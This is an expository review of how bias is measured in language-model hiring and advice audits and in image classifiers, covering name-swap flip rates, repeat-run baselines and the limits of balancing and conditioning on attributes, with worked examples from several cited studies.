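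A low flip rate after a name swap doesn't show that a model is unaffected by race when it is indicated in other ways. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three language models. They indicated the user's race through a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement. The average answers for Black and white users were almost the same when the cue was a name, but often differed when it was dialect or an explicit statement. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, even the direction of the difference depended on the cue.

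### Language models that screen job applicants

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés for entry-level jobs on a scale from 0 to 100. They randomly assigned each candidate's experience, education and skills. Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower.

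These small differences matter because many scores lie close to any cutoff an employer might choose. With a cutoff of 80, about 35% of candidates would pass. Black women's chance of passing would be 1.7 percentage points higher than white men's, and Black men's 1.4 points lower. The same researchers later tested four more models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), all five models favoured women and most gave Black men lower scores than white men. Each résumé had only one name, so this design measures average effects and can't count decision flips.

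Gao and colleagues used pairs of applications that were identical except for the name. They asked 14 models for a yes or a no on each of 24,024 pairs, and reported how often only one of the two applicants got a yes. These counts give the flip rates for four of the models:

| Model and release year | Yes for the white name only | Yes for the Black name only | Flip rate | White minus Black yes rate |
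|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2023 | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | +2.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | −3.0 points |
| GPT-oss-120b, 2025 | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% | −0.2 points |
| Gemma 4 31B, 2026 | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | −0.7 points |

GPT-oss-120b's decisions flipped twice as often as GPT-3.5's, but it had almost no gap because the flips went about equally in both directions. Gemma's decisions flipped least often, but its gap was too large to be due to chance.

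None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured white names, and nine significantly favoured Black ones. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, which it may be, but GPT-3.5 is their only model from 2023.

An and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, which scored women 0.45 points higher than men. In Gao's test it favored men, returning "yes" for them 1.9 percentage points more often than for women. The two studies may have used different versions of the model. They also tested different parts of the range of candidates. GPT-3.5 returned "yes" for 91% of Gao's applicants, so the name could change the answer only for the weakest, while An's cutoff of 80 separates the top third from the rest.

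Other audits also disagree. In *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants’ names* (2024), the University of Washington reported that three models ranking résumés favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names only 11% of the time. These percentages show how often a group came out ahead, not by how much. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues found that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. They suspect this results from developers' efforts to correct bias after the main training. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* offers a similar explanation, but neither study tested it. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) lists further results, including an audit with 750,000 prompts that found a preference for white women's names.

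### Realistic details

Most of these tests give the model little beyond a job title and a candidate. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) added details that a real employer might include. All of its prompts told the model not to discriminate. With simple prompts, four openly available models showed gaps of less than about 2 percentage points in interview rates. When the prompt also included a company's name, location and a description of its culture, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates.

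GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction when the prompt included details about Meta. The gaps disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning before answering, and returned when the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates. Removing the mentions of diversity from Meta's description of its culture left the gaps about the same size, which suggests that those phrases were not the main cause.

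The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped when the candidate's race or gender changed, and found no mention of either attribute in its reasoning.

They also tried résumés without names. Some models favoured candidates more when the résumé listed membership of an alumni network at Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black, than when it listed one at Georgetown or Emory. Colleges differ in more than race, but the gap shrank when the researchers neutralised the directions associated with race and gender in the models' internal numbers. They had found these directions using different texts, so this is fairly good evidence that the models were responding to race. The check requires access to a model's internals as well as its outputs.

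In the newest of these audits, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a large version of Qwen3.5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The gap in yes answers was −0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to +0.2.

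This rules out much of the bias that earlier studies found, but only for prompts like those Vohra and Ravikiran used. They kept their prompts minimal and turned off the models' reasoning where they could. Karvonen and Marks also found little bias with simple prompts, so the newer models might still become biased when given details about a company, or they might equally have improved. Finding out would require testing the newer models with realistic prompts.

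Vohra and Ravikiran also had the models rank four candidates side by side. The models declared a tie every time the applications differed only in the names. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, which suggests that the ties did not conceal a preference about the names, even though the models usually identified the name comparisons as tests of fairness when asked. When the researchers varied the quality of the applications to disguise the test, the ties disappeared and there was still no clear effect of race. Being first in the list helped a candidate about as much as any difference between groups, and possibly more.

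In one check, the researchers reworded the instructions, and Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. This result was misleading because the Black names in that subset happened to be on weaker applications. The difference almost vanished when the researchers compared the same applications.

### Flips that happen without a swap

A language model can answer the same prompt differently on different days. It calculates a probability for each possible next word and usually picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable word, and describe the resulting decisions as deterministic. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers, because some services add randomness that the customer can't control.

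Some of GPT-oss-120b's 11.7% may therefore have nothing to do with names. To find out, a tester can send each application twice with the same name and count the disagreements. If the chance of a yes is p, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% for an evenly balanced decision and 18% when p is 0.1. If the chance becomes q after the swap, the answers before and after differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). A little algebra shows that

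flip rate after the swap − average repeat flip rate for the two names = average of (p − q)²

Squaring makes small effects almost invisible. Suppose two models each process 1,000 applications, first with a man's name and then with a woman's:

- Model A always gives 800 applications the same answer. For the other 200, the chance of a yes is 50% with the man's name and 60% with the woman's.
- Model B always gives 750 applications the same answer and decides 200 at random, with a 50% chance of a yes under either name. For the last 50, the name settles the answer, in favour of the man in 25 cases and the woman in the other 25.

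For model A, two runs disagree on about 100 applications with the man's name (200 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5) and 96 with the woman's (200 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4), an average of 98. The expected results are:

| | Repeat flip rate | Flip rate after the swap | Change in the share of yes answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9.8% | 10.0% | +2 points |
| Model B | 10.0% | 15.0% | 0 |

Model A favours women on every borderline application, but the swap raises its flip rate by only 0.2 points, far too little to detect with 1,000 applications. Its bias is easier to see in the direction of the flips, with about 60 towards yes and 40 towards no. Model B's bias doesn't change the share of yes answers, but it raises the flip rate by 5 points, which is hard to explain by chance. A tester should therefore report both how far the flip rate exceeds the repeat rate and how many flips go in each direction.

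Random flips are equally likely in either direction, so a test of direction doesn't need repeat runs. Gao and colleagues use McNemar's test, which compares the two counts of flips, b and c:

(|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

Chance alone gives a result above 3.84 about one time in twenty. GPT-3.5's flips give about 186, and GPT-oss-120b's give about 0.5. Model A's 60 flips one way and 40 the other give 3.6, just below 3.84, so a tester would need more applications to be confident.

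Even if decisions flip more often than the repeat rate, that doesn't prove the model responds to gender or race, because it may just respond to particular names. Replacing one white man's name with another's gives a baseline for flips caused by the name alone. Vohra and Ravikiran included this kind of comparison in their rankings by splitting names from the same demographic group into made-up groups.

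The baseline must also compare the same number of answers as the test. If both decisions are equally likely, two runs disagree half the time, but six runs disagree at least once 97% of the time. Morla and colleagues report making a similar mistake in an earlier draft. They compared the spread of scores across six demographic groups with the difference between two repeat runs and interpreted the ratio of about 2.4 as substantial bias, although random variation alone would give about 2.25.

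In the corrected study, three Claude models and Llama 3.1 8B made 7,909 decisions. Under one set of instructions, changing a white man's name to one from another group flipped as many as 21% of Claude Haiku's hiring decisions. Yet Haiku's scores varied no more across the six groups than would be expected from repeat runs. Of 34 combinations of model, task and instructions, four showed a statistically significant difference between groups, all in hiring. In each, white men's names scored lowest, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest-scoring group. Because the study used only five names per group, it can't show whether the group or the particular names caused these differences.

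When a model's scores are very consistent, even a small difference between groups can give a large effect size. Researchers often calculate effect size by dividing the difference in scores by the typical variation within a group, and call the result large if it exceeds 0.8. If a model's scores typically vary by only 1 point, a difference of 2 points out of 100 gives an effect size of 2. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of résumé screening, attributes some of its largest effect sizes partly to this consistency, so the difference in points should appear alongside the effect size.

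### When the attribute is relevant

In hiring, a flip in either direction after a name swap is a fault, but in some other tasks a flip may be correct. In *BELIEFSIM*, Borah, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict whether a particular person would believe a news claim, given facts such as the person's age, gender or education. They then swapped one of these facts, for example "male" for "female", and counted how many predictions flipped. Some flips may reflect real differences between people, since groups differ in which false claims they believe.

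To separate these from stereotypes, the researchers selected claims that both groups had believed equally often, so the swapped fact did not help predict the answer. Llama 3 8B still flipped a third of its predictions when the person's education changed, while Mistral 7B flipped none.

Borah and colleagues warn that even flips like Llama's do not prove stereotyping, and that a low flip rate doesn't guarantee fairness, because a model can use an attribute indirectly through beliefs or other facts correlated with it. Mistral's written answers illustrate the second warning. On the 36 test cases for education, every answer mentioned the person's education. One treated finishing school as a reason to doubt a sensational claim, and another described someone who had not finished as less able to make an informed judgement. But no prediction changed, so the flip rate was zero.

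## Why conditioning on an attribute can leave the bias in place

Developers who discover that their hair-colour classifier relies on gender will usually try to fix it by conditioning on gender, which means holding it fixed. They might train the classifier on equal shares of blond men and blond women, train separately for each gender, or give the classifier each person's gender as an input. Joshi and colleagues warn in a 2019 paper that bias from unbalanced data "may not be fixed by just conditioning on bias inducing attributes". Their only explanation is that the imbalance may have nothing to do with an immutable attribute, and they don't test the claim. Other researchers have since found several ways conditioning fails and some cases where it works.

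### Holding sex fixed in a recommendation

Joshi and colleagues use conditioning for a different purpose. Their REVISE algorithm recommends changes that would get someone a better decision, and advice to change one's sex or birth month would be useless. For their records of twins, they therefore trained a generative model to produce the other 121 columns for a given sex and birth month. REVISE then searches by changing the latent code while keeping sex and birth month at their original values.

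No recommendation can then involve changing sex, but the decision model can still depend on it. For example, a lender might require 10 points and give 1 point for every $10,000 of income, plus 3 points for being a man. A woman who earns $60,000 has 6 points, so REVISE would recommend an income of $100,000. A man with the same income has 9 points and needs to earn only $70,000. The woman has to raise her income by $40,000 and the man by $10,000, even though neither recommendation mentions sex.

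Holding gender fixed would also ruin a decision-change test, because the count of gender changes would be zero for every classifier.

The method keeps fixed only the attributes that someone has listed as immutable. One recommendation for the twins' parents was to reduce the number of earlier births from eight to one, which is impossible. Joshi and colleagues concede that the recommendations for this dataset aren't practical.

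### What balancing changes

Balancing the training data is a common way to condition on an attribute. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) study a version that gives each training example a weight:

weight = P(label) × P(attribute) ÷ P(label and attribute together)

Based on the counts in CelebA's training set, each blond man gets a weight of 7.3 and each blond woman a weight of 0.62. After weighting, 14.9% of both men and women are blond, so gender alone no longer helps to predict hair colour. Developers can get a similar result by discarding pictures from the larger groups.

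Balancing the training data can work very well. Schrouff and colleagues trained networks to tell low handwritten digits from high ones, with red or blue noise covering the top of each picture. When the colour usually matched the label in training, the network correctly classified 72% of new pictures in which colour and label were unrelated, and 38% in its worst group. Training on balanced data raised these figures to 88% and 84%.

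### Other signs of gender remain

Faces are harder, because a classifier uses visible features such as lipstick, which can still predict hair colour after developers have balanced the recorded gender. For example, a dataset might contain 400 photographs, 100 for each combination of gender and hair colour. If 60 of the blond women, 20 of the black-haired women and none of the men wear red lipstick, then 60 of the 80 people with lipstick are blond. A classifier can therefore improve its accuracy by using lipstick, even though gender and hair colour are balanced.

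Schrouff and colleagues created an extreme case of this by making the colour of the noise depend on both the digit and the attribute they balanced. On new pictures where the colour was unrelated to the digit, the network misclassified essentially every picture in its worst group.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested balancing on ordinary photographs in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*. They used two collections, COCO, which is labelled with objects, and imSitu, which is labelled with activities such as cooking. To measure how much information about gender a network's answers contain, they trained a second network, the attacker, to guess the person's gender from those answers alone. Random guesses would be right half the time.

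The true labels also reveal gender, because men and women appear with different objects. Wang and colleagues therefore compared the network's answers with true labels to which they had added random mistakes, until the labels were as inaccurate as the network. They call the difference between the two results bias amplification:

| Attacker's accuracy in guessing gender | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
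|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the true labels | 67.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| From the network's answers | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
| From true labels with random mistakes | 60.5% | 52.9% | 56.5% | 53.2% |
| Bias amplification (second row minus third) | 9.9 points | 10.4 points | 20.5 points | 21.6 points |

Balancing removed nearly all the information about gender from the labels but hardly changed the amplification. Wang and colleagues suspect that unlabelled features are the cause. For example, children might often appear in pictures of cooking, and they appear with women more often than with men. A network that uses the presence of a child to predict cooking would then predict it too often for women, even if the training data showed equal numbers of men and women cooking.

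The amplification figures probably overstate the problem, because the attacker received the network's raw scores but only yes-or-no true labels, and scores carry more detail. The second row avoids this comparison. There, balancing made gender clearly harder to guess from the answers on COCO but made little difference on imSitu.

Another experiment suggests that the surroundings matter. Wang and colleagues covered the people in the COCO pictures with black boxes, and the attacker still guessed their gender correctly 64% of the time from the network's answers. Some of this accuracy comes from real differences in the objects around men and women, and the size of the box may also be a clue.

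Adversarial training worked better. In this method, a critic is trained to predict gender from the network's internal numbers, and the network is penalised when the critic succeeds. This cut the amplification from 9.9 to 4.6 points on COCO and from 20.5 to 6.6 on imSitu, while lowering F1, a measure of accuracy, by about one point on COCO and two on imSitu. Combining it with balanced data reduced the amplification further, to 2.5 and 4.6 points, but accuracy fell much more because balancing had removed about 73% of the COCO training pictures and 40% of the imSitu ones.

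### The imbalance may be in another attribute

The feature that causes the bias may be unrelated to gender. Suppose 90% of the blond people and 10% of the black-haired people in a photo collection posed outdoors, with the same shares among men and women. Balancing the data by gender or training separately for each gender would leave the bias in place, because guessing hair color from the background would still be right 90% of the time for both men and women. A test that edited only gender might find no flips, even though replacing the background could flip nearly every decision.

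Schrouff and colleagues ran a similar experiment with their digit pictures. They added a green cross on the left or right of each picture, linked its position to the label, and balanced only the noise colour. Accuracy on pictures without these links was 65%, compared with 88% when colour was the only misleading cue.

In *Mitigating Bias Using Model-Agnostic Data Attribution*, De Coninck, Leroux and Simoens trained gender classifiers on 3,000 men and 3,000 women from CelebA. In one version, 2,000 of the women and none of the men were blond. On balanced test pictures, the classifier was 23 to 28 points more accurate for women than for men, depending on the training settings. Making blond hair about equally common among men and women in the training data reduced the gap to 5 points. When eyeglasses were the unbalanced attribute, balancing reduced the gap from 21–23 points to 10.

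De Coninck and colleagues think the remaining gaps come from CelebA's other 38 attributes, which they didn't balance. This is plausible, but a gap between men and women in a gender classifier only means that the classifier predicts "woman" too often. Changing the decision threshold could remove the gap without changing which features the classifier uses.

Balancing a dataset across every attribute isn't practical. CelebA's 40 binary attributes have 2⁴⁰ possible combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, far more than the number of photographs. Even a dataset that large would be balanced only for the labeled attributes.

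### Groups that contain only one label

Joshi's more biased classifier learned only from images of black-haired men and blond women. Training a separate classifier for each gender wouldn't help with these data, because every man has black hair and the classifier for men can be right every time by always predicting "black". Weighting can't help either, because there are no blond men to give more weight to, and the formula for the weight would divide by their probability, which is zero.

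Some researchers add a penalty during training instead. The older penalties are meant to make the network's internal numbers independent of the irrelevant attribute. In *Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*, Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021) argue that this is too strict, because it would penalise even a perfect hair-colour classifier if more women than men are blond. They therefore require independence only among pictures with the same label, as in their test of finished networks.

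They prove the point for a simple linear case. Let S be the real evidence in the picture, such as hair colour, and let the irrelevant attribute B be partly related to it:

label = ζS

B = αS + noise

A perfect classifier outputs ζS. Its covariance with B is ζα × the variance of S, which is zero only if the label doesn't depend on S, the data aren't biased or every picture has the same S. In all other cases, the older penalties would be nonzero even for a perfect classifier. The new penalty would be zero, because fixing the label also fixes S, so that only noise makes B vary.

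Reimers and colleagues tested this on photographs of cats and dogs, using fur colour as the irrelevant attribute. They trained on sets of equal size with different shares of dark-furred dogs, and always included the same share of light-furred cats. The test pictures had no link between fur and species:

| Dark-furred dogs in training | Ordinary training | Penalty for any dependence on fur | Penalty only among pictures with the same label |
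|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.7% | 61.1% | 61.5% |
| 10% | 80.0% | 75.9% | 80.1% |
| 20% | 84.5% | 81.6% | 85.5% |
| 50% | 85.9% | 86.3% | 86.0% |
| 90% | 77.3% | 75.7% | 79.1% |
| 100% | 61.2% | 60.6% | 61.6% |

The new penalty beat the old one in every biased set, but it never improved on ordinary training by more than 2 points. By contrast, raising the share of dark-furred dogs and light-furred cats in the training pictures from zero to 10%, which took fewer than 250 pictures, improved ordinary training by 17 points.

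At 0%, every dog in training has light fur and every cat has dark fur. Fur colour doesn't vary within either label, so the new penalty is zero whichever feature the network uses. The old penalty doesn't help either, because fur colour and species are perfectly correlated in these data, so a network can't predict one without predicting the other.

Their experiment with artificial pictures seems to contradict this. Every cross in the training set was green and every square was violet, yet the new penalties raised accuracy on unbiased pictures from 82% to 84–85%. The improvement may come from how they chose the training settings. They compared settings on a separate set of unbiased pictures, which must have included violet crosses and green squares, so those combinations could influence the result even though the network never trained on them.

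The method also assumes that the attribute has no real effect on the label when people use the classifier. Reimers and colleagues give the example of predicting absence from work while ignoring pregnancy. In that case, sex affects the chance of absence, so their argument doesn't apply.

### Selection can create a correlation

Conditioning can also create a bias that wasn't there before. Start with 400 people, in whom blond hair and smiling are unrelated, and keep only those who are blond, smiling or both:

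| | Smiling | Not smiling |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 100 | 100 |
| Not blond | 100 | 100, all removed |

Before the selection, half of the smiling people and half of the others were blond. Afterwards, half of the smiling people are blond (100 of 200), but so is everyone who isn't smiling (100 of 100). The correlation between the two traits is now:

(100 × 0 − 100 × 100) ÷ √(200 × 100 × 200 × 100) = −0.5

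A hair-colour classifier trained on these 300 people can answer "blond" whenever someone isn't smiling and never be wrong about them. An advertising agency could produce such a collection by accident if it kept only photographs of people who were blond or smiling. Weighting can't remove the bias because one of the four groups, people who are neither blond nor smiling, is empty.

Schrouff and colleagues show that balancing can have the same effect when the attribute and the evidence both influence the label. Imagine a classifier that predicts whether readers will mark a product review as helpful. Good reviews are more likely to get this mark, and so are long ones. There are 200 long and 200 short reviews, and half of each are good:

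| | Marked helpful | Not marked helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 80 good, 40 poor | 20 good, 60 poor |
| Short | 60 good, 20 poor | 40 good, 80 poor |

To balance length against the label, a developer picks 60 reviews at random from each of the four cells. On average, this keeps 40 + 15 = 55 good reviews among the 120 long ones (46%) and 45 + 20 = 65 among the 120 short ones (54%). Length and quality were unrelated before the sampling, but now the short reviews are more likely to be good.

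If the developer then adds a penalty that makes predictions independent of length, the classifier has to ignore some of what it knows about quality. Schrouff and colleagues found this problem in an experiment with Amazon reviews, where they altered common words to create an artificial attribute. On the original data, the penalty made accuracy nearly the same however strongly the attribute was linked to the label. On balanced data, a moderate penalty made accuracy less stable, and the classifiers were less accurate overall.

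### Suppressing one cue can strengthen another

Even when conditioning does stop a network from using an attribute, the network may switch to something else. Jung and colleagues, who presented their work at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, studied this with pairs of faces edited to change sex. Their causal graph has three hidden attributes, each of which affects a different part of the photograph:

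hair colour (Y) → visible hair colour (X_Y)

sex (A) → jaw, beard and similar features (X_A)

hair length (G) → visible hair length (X_G)

The three parts together make up the photograph. Sex and hair length are correlated, but sex doesn't cause hair length in this graph. An edit to sex therefore changes X_A but not X_G, so a classifier can pass the test for sex while relying heavily on hair length.

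Their theorem limits how unequal such a classifier's answers can be. It concerns equalized odds, which requires the same rates of each answer for men and women with the same true hair colour. For a classifier whose predictions never change when sex does:

|P(Ŷ = y′ | A = 0, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = y′ | A = 1, Y = y)| ≤ Σ P(X_Y | Y = y) × max |P(Ŷ = y′ | X_Y, X_G) − P(Ŷ = y′ | X_Y, X_G′)|

The left side is the difference between the sexes among people with the same true hair colour y. On the right, the maximum is the most that changing hair length could alter the prediction for a given visible hair colour, and the sum averages this over all visible hair colours.

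Each sex's rate can be written as an average over the visible features. The jaw and beard don't affect this average because the classifier doesn't respond to them. Visible hair colour has the same distribution for both sexes once the true colour is fixed, so only hair length can cause a difference between the rates. An average difference can't exceed the largest one, which proves the limit.

Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of blond people with long hair and 50% of those with short hair, whatever their sex. By the theorem, its recognition rates for blond women and blond men can differ by at most 40 points. If 80% of blond women and 10% of blond men have long hair, the gap is 0.7 × 40 = 28 points. If long hair were equally common in both sexes, the gap would be zero, even though the classifier is sensitive to hair length.

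The theorem assumes that visible hair colour doesn't depend on hair length once the true colour is fixed. This is doubtful in photographs, because longer hair shows more of the colour. Some flips after a haircut may therefore happen because the classifier has less evidence of hair colour, rather than because it uses length as a sign of sex.

Jung and colleagues compared ordinary training with two methods that use edited faces. Paired training penalises a network for responding differently to a face and its sex-edited version. Distillation trains a new network, the student, to imitate an ordinary one, the teacher. For each pair of faces, the student has to match the average of the teacher's two responses:

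target = ½ × (teacher's response to the original + teacher's response to the edited face)

Because both versions have the same target, the student has no reason to respond to the edit. The final version also includes the paired penalty. On CelebA's blond-hair label, the results were:

| Training | Accuracy | Flips after editing sex | Flips after editing hair length | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
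| Ordinary | 95.53% | 10.26% | 15.27% | 47.10 points |
| Paired | 94.10% | 2.53% | 20.37% | 51.01 points |
| Distillation | 93.08% | 4.44% | 10.85% | 13.23 points |

The last column shows the largest difference between the sexes across all true hair colours and answers. Paired training removed three-quarters of the flips caused by editing sex, but didn't reduce this gap.

It's less certain that paired training made the gap worse. The gap had a standard deviation of 5.57 points across the four ordinary training runs, so a rise of 3.91 could easily be due to chance. The average gap also rose slightly in the paper's two other collections, which makes chance a little less likely. The extra flips from editing hair length amount to about 8 of 160 pictures, and the paper gives no standard deviation for them. The drop to 13 points with distillation is far too large to be due to chance.

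Jung and colleagues attribute this drop to an ordinary network relying less on hair length than a paired one, and to the student inheriting that lower reliance. When they used a paired network as the teacher, the gap was 34.49 points, which supports the explanation. But the student's decisions also flipped less often after hair-length edits than its ordinary teacher's did, which imitation alone wouldn't produce.

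Hair length may not be the only substitute. Jung and colleagues also used the paired network's internal numbers to predict whether someone had a fringe or wore a hat, and these predictions were slightly more accurate than those for hair length. A network can encode such features without using them, so editing the fringe and the hat would better test whether it uses them.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) named the general problem in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, after the arcade game in which another mole pops up whenever the player hits one. They built a collection called UrbanCars, in which each picture shows a city car or a country car on a city or country background, with another object nearby. As *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes, the background matches the car's label in 95% of the 8,000 training pictures, and so, independently, does the object. The expected numbers are:

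| | Object matches | Object doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches | 7,220 | 380 |
| Background doesn't match | 380 | 20 |

The background and the object start out as equally good shortcuts. If a developer balances the backgrounds, a rule based on the background is right only half the time, but one based on the object is still right 95% of the time. Li and colleagues found that methods for reducing reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on others, both here and on the ImageNet photo collection.

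UrbanCars is convenient for measuring such a switch because its pictures consist of separate layers. *Inference Dynamics* changes the background and the object separately, and its main experiments don't need a generative model.

Cues can also compete when nobody suppresses one. *MiMu* (2025) trained networks on pictures with misleading backgrounds, misleading watermarks or both. Backgrounds alone reduced accuracy the most, watermarks alone reduced it the least, and the two together fell in between. The paper attributes this to the networks relying less on the background when both were present.

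A penalty can cause a similar switch. When Schrouff and colleagues penalised a network for depending on the noise colour in pictures that also had the misleading green cross, its accuracy in the worst group fell to chance level. They suspect the network had begun to rely on the cross alone.

### When conditioning works

Schrouff and colleagues prove that balancing is enough if two conditions hold. For a hair-colour classifier balanced by gender, they are roughly:

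1. Among people of the same gender, nothing in the photograph except the real evidence of hair colour is related to the hair-colour label or to that evidence.
2. Among people with the same hair-colour label, the real evidence is not related to gender.

The first condition fails if blond women wear lipstick more often than black-haired women, or if blond people pose outdoors more often. The second fails if CelebA's labellers called the same shade blond on a woman and brown on a man. Developers therefore have to choose the right attribute and make sure that no other cue carries the same information. They also need examples of every combination of label and attribute, and a network that learns to use the real evidence. Balancing can sometimes succeed without meeting both of the conditions in the proof, but it isn't guaranteed to.

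The digits with coloured noise met these conditions, but CelebA probably doesn't. Schrouff and colleagues trained blond-hair networks on 4,096 balanced CelebA pictures. On balanced test pictures, these networks were 67% accurate in the worst group, up from 31% for networks trained on the original data but still well below their overall accuracy of 84%. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet raised worst-group accuracy to 73%, but hardly reduced the difference in error rates between men and women. Schrouff and colleagues suspect another confounder, perhaps several weak ones together, because no labelled attribute was strongly correlated with blond hair in the balanced data.

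They also penalised differences between men and women with the same hair-colour label. This reduced the equalized-odds gap to 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, but accuracy in the worst group fell to 15%. A network can satisfy equalized odds by being equally bad at recognising blond men and blond women, so the gap is meaningful only alongside each group's accuracy.

Jung and colleagues' results also show that weighting can reduce the bias without removing it. On CelebA, it cut the equalized-odds gap from 47 to 24 points and flips after sex edits from 10.3% to 5.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy. For their smile classifier on the LFW photographs, the flip rate stayed at about 18%. Their conclusion that methods of this kind have little effect on flips fits the LFW result but not the CelebA results.

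Developers can also add the missing combinations. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trains a teacher model on a small, carefully selected set of scans without the shortcut, then trains a student model on the biased data to imitate the teacher's internal layers. Compared with most other methods, this one produced a smaller gap in detection rates between scans where the shortcut helped and scans where it misled, even when the shortcut was very common. It worked less well on chest X-rays when the shortcut was a noise pattern, perhaps because the noise hid useful texture.

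*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* fills in the missing combinations by generating versions of each training scan as if taken from a different view. Adding these to the training data made diagnoses less likely to change with the view, without making the classifiers worse at detecting effusion. The experiment planted and tested for only one shortcut. Real scans contain other cues, such as tubes and pacemakers, and the classifiers might have learned to rely on those instead.
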